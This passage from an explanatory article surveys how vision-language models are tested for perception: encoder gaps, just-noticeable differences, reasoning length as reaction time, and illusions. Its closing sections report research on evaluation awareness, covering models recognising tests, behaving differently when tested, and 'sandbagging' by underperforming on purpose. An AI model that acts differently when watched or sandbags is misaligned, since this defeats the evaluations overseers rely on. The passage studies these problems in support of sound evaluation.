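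The table gives the results for one encoder, DINOv2. The developers of the complete model had trained only the connecting network and kept both the encoder and the language model frozen.

| Task | Guessing | Encoder alone | Complete model | Complete model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a spot across two views of a scene | 25% | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Match parts of similar objects | 25% | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
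| Say which object is nearer | 50% | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Match the style of a painting | 50% | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |

The complete model did little better with the pictures than without them, and it did worse on the matching tasks. It also gave much the same mix of answers when the image was blank, which suggests that its answers mostly reflected the tendencies of its language model.

Fu and colleagues looked for where the information was lost. They could still read it from the picture's activations in most layers of the language model, so the connecting network hadn't destroyed it. Tuning the prompt helped only slightly. When they fine-tuned the encoder, the connecting network and the language model separately, with the same number of adjustable weights each time, fine-tuning the language model gave the largest improvement on most tasks. The main problem was therefore that the language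 model didn't use the information it received.

The comparison favours the encoder, because the researchers chose a suitable calculation for each task and, for judging depth, trained an extra output network. The encoder's score shows what information is available, not what the encoder would do by itself. The language model in these tests was also already old in 2025, although three more widely used models showed the same kind of drop. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, 2026) reports that models from four families hold reliable visual evidence but under-use it, and that highlighting the relevant parts of the image improves their accuracy without any training.

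The language model can also make up for a weak encoder. Takishita, Gala and colleagues found this in three other models, in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*. An encoder's score is therefore a poor guide to the complete system, which may do better or worse, and the experimenter should test both.

### Just-noticeable differences

A *just-noticeable difference* is a threshold, the smallest change a subject reports. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, measured it in 20 models and 12 people. They paired each original picture with increasingly distorted copies and asked the model whether it noticed a difference. The threshold was the first distortion level at which the model said yes, provided it also said yes at the next two. Most distortions had 50 levels, and JPEG compression had 100.

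| Change to the picture | People | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Brightness | 8.9 | 19.7 | 20.3 | 32.0 |
| Contrast | 3.4 | 15.6 | 15.0 | 25.7 |
| Noise | 2.2 | 8.7 | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| Faint text over the picture | 1.7 | 20.4 | 25.2 | 41.0 |
| JPEG compression | 52.7 | 44.4 | 41.3 | 98.2 |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. The scores are also hard to interpret as limits of vision, even for models of that time. The procedure never presents two identical pictures, so a model that always answered yes, the pictures differ, would get a threshold of 1 and appear to see better than people. A model biased towards answering no would appear nearly blind. Several small models gave unusable answers more than 80% of the time, and the procedure counted these as failures to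 notice a difference.

In a separate comparison of four models, naming the type of distortion in the question lowered the threshold for blur by an average of 38%. People also did a different task from the models. They moved a slider until they saw the image flicker, which probably makes small changes easier to notice than comparing two still pictures does.

A forced choice avoids most of these problems. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported a change in contrast only when the change covered about half the available range, yet Kumaran and colleagues found that the same model chose the higher-contrast patch correctly 92% of the time. The pictures and the sizes of the differences weren't the same, so the two results don't measure the gap between the methods, but they show how misleading the yes-or-no threshold could be by itself.

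### Reasoning length as reaction time

Psychologists often time people's responses, because two tasks that people always get right can still differ in difficulty. People find a red T among black Ts about equally fast however many letters there are. If the other letters are red Ls and black Ts, each extra letter slows the search. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) looks for the same pattern in models that write out their reasoning, using the number of reasoning tokens in place of reaction time.

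OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used about 5 more tokens for each letter added to the mixed display when the red T was present, and almost none for each letter added to the easy one. It was still 98% correct on mixed displays of 32 letters, so accuracy alone would hardly have revealed the difference. Across 16 combinations of task, display size and whether the target was present, its token counts correlated at 0.73 with people's reaction times.

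In the mixed displays, people slow down more per letter when the target is missing, presumably because they have to check everything. GPT-5.5 did the opposite, adding about 5 tokens per letter when the target was present and 3 when it was missing. Wick takes this as a sign that models search differently from people. But when the same model searched for a black T among black Ls, it added 3.8 tokens per letter when the target was present and 12.5 when it was missing, which matches the human pattern. The reversal may therefore be specific to the coloured displays.

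Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 automatically adjusts how much it reasons. It typically used about five tokens on the coloured displays, so its token counts were nearly useless as a measure of difficulty. In a test with short bars, it reported a tilted bar in 49 of 100 displays that contained only vertical ones. GPT-5.5 made no mistakes on these displays, but used a median of 241 tokens, compared with 69 when it had to rule out a vertical bar among tilted ones. Experimenters need to record both errors and reasoning length, because the same difficulty caused errors in Claude and longer reasoning in GPT-5.5.

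The question named a tilted bar in one of those conditions and a vertical bar in the other. Wick notes that this difference in wording could account for part of the effect.

### The same picture under different questions

In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) systematically varied the question. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the fins at their ends, and they still look unequal after a person has measured them. Watanabe drew new pictures of 25 such illusions. Each had a reversed version, in which the fins or other surroundings usually favoured the opposite answer, and a control version without the elements that cause the illusion.

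Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 answered eight forms of each question, with extended thinking off and on, giving 460,800 answers in total. One form asked which line was actually longer. Most of the others asked which line looked longer, and one of these first stated that the lines were the same length. In some control pictures the lines really did differ in length by 10%, to check that the models could detect a difference.

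| Model and setting | Illusion answers when asked for the physical fact | Illusion answers about appearance, after being told the truth | Correct on a real 10% difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, thinking off | 13% | 71% | 77% |
| Haiku, thinking on | 3% | 81% | 100% |
| Sonnet, thinking off | 0.4% | 89% | 99% |
| Sonnet, thinking on | 0.6% | 87% | 100% |

The reports changed almost completely with the wording, though the pictures were the same. The two kinds of answer don't contradict each other, since a person would also say that the lines look different but are equal. But an experimenter who asked only one of the questions would form a very different idea of what the models see from one who asked only the other.

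Some of the illusion answers came from the phrasing, because the question "Even so, which line looks longer?" encourages the model to name a line. Watanabe therefore took only the answers that named a side and counted how often, across the normal and reversed pictures, it was the side favoured by the illusion. A fixed preference for one side would give 50%. Sonnet with thinking scored 85%, so its answers depended on the picture. Haiku without thinking scored 55%, so its high rate of illusion answers is poor evidence that it responded to the elements that cause the illusion.

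Other answers came from recognising a famous figure. In the Kanizsa triangle, three notched discs create the impression of a triangle that isn't there. When the notches face outwards, the impression disappears, but the models still reported a triangle in 90% to 100% of cases. They gave similar false reports for several figures known for appearing to move or spiral.

A model could also answer the physical question correctly by recognising the figure. If it has learned that the lines in this figure are always equal, it can answer "same" without comparing them. Watanabe's experiment can't rule this out because it put the real 10% differences only in the plain control pictures. A Müller-Lyer figure whose lines really differ in length would provide the missing test. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports that many models keep their answer to an illusion when the picture has changed.

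A model's report is most useful when there is a right answer to score it against. If a model names the longer line correctly over many controlled pictures, it has discriminated between the lines, and it doesn't matter that the response was a word. A report of "no difference" is much weaker evidence, because the model may have the information and not use it. Reports about appearance have no right answer. Reversing the picture can show whether these reports depend on the picture, but we can't tell from Watanabe's results whether a model has something like the illusion or has learned how people describe it.

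### Telling a test from ordinary use

All these experiments assume that the subject would respond the same way if nobody were testing it. That assumption is doubtful for a model that can distinguish tests from ordinary use, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models, using 746 transcripts of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions about whether it came from a test. The transcript's score was the proportion of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers calculated each model's AUC from these scores. This is the measure from the X-ray studies, and guessing gives 0.5. The AUCs ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each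 of the three companies did best, so models released since may do better still.

The transcripts had confounds of their own. About 76% of the test transcripts were chats, compared with 56% of the ordinary ones. A model that called every chat a test and every coding session ordinary use would have scored about 0.60, which is above chance but well below the measured scores. Li and colleagues also found that scores depended on which AI model had produced the ordinary transcripts. All six models in one comparison rated those from Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like, and which model produced the transcript explained 11% of the variation in scores. The researchers partly corrected for this. They also chose questions separately for each model, because a fixed set could lower the AUC by up to 0.08.

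Models can register the difference between a test and real use without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found a direction for this difference in the activations of each of six open models. They used 16 pairs of prompts, such as one that introduced a real user and one that introduced an AI evaluator. In the best layer of every model, the direction distinguished honesty-test questions from real users' messages with an AUC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the test questions showed no sign of test recognition.

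The honesty questions and the users' messages differ in subject and style, so the direction may partly reflect those differences. The researchers also found almost no correlation between the internal signal and what the models wrote, but so few outputs mentioned a test that a strong correlation was hardly possible. The results still show that a model's failure to mention a test is poor evidence that it hasn't detected one.

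A model's ability to recognise a test weakens behavioural tests because the clues that identify a test may be present on every trial. Shuffling the sides or balancing the rewards does not remove them. A model that behaves more carefully when it detects a test may be less careful in use. It may also perform badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

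A system can hide an ability by choosing at random, which makes a failure weaker evidence that it can't discriminate. A pass is still good evidence that it can, because a system can't score 90% on a well-controlled forced choice without registering the difference. Neither result shows what the system does when it isn't being tested.

### What carries over to systems without language

If a game-playing agent's training never included a bare wall with two coloured cards, the unfamiliar scene may change what it does, even if it has no idea of a test. The experimenter can train a classifier to tell test frames from ordinary ones, find out which features distinguish them, and remove as many as possible. Starting with ordinary frames and altering one object is often better. Sandbagging seems much less likely in an image encoder or a protein predictor, because it requires a goal that a low score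 would serve.

Logits are as useful for an agent that chooses between buttons as for a model that chooses between words, because a preference for one button can hide discrimination just as Qwen's reluctance to answer "below" did. A gap like the one between encoders and complete models also appeared in the robots whose activations registered a newly named object that they usually didn't reach for.

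Recognition can mislead an experimenter even when the system has never read about an illusion, because the system may respond to a familiar scene as a whole and ignore the object that has changed. Watanabe's reversed pictures suggest that an experimenter can check for this by changing the object so that the correct response changes too, then seeing whether the system's response also changes.

Reasoning length has an equivalent only in non-verbal systems that can vary how much computation they do, such as an agent that plans longer before some moves than others. An encoder that does the same calculations for every picture has no equivalent. An experimenter also can't ask a non-verbal system separately about how a picture looks and what it physically contains. The experimenter can reward an agent for choosing the longer line and then show it the Müller-Lyer figure, but its choice won't reveal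 whether it is judging how long the lines look or how long they are.

The biggest loss with a non-verbal system is the ability to give it instructions. An experimenter can tell a talking model in one sentence to compare the contrast of two patches, and Chen and colleagues made their models more sensitive to blur just by mentioning it. A non-verbal system has to learn from rewards or examples which difference matters, and when it fails, the experimenter can't simply reword the question.
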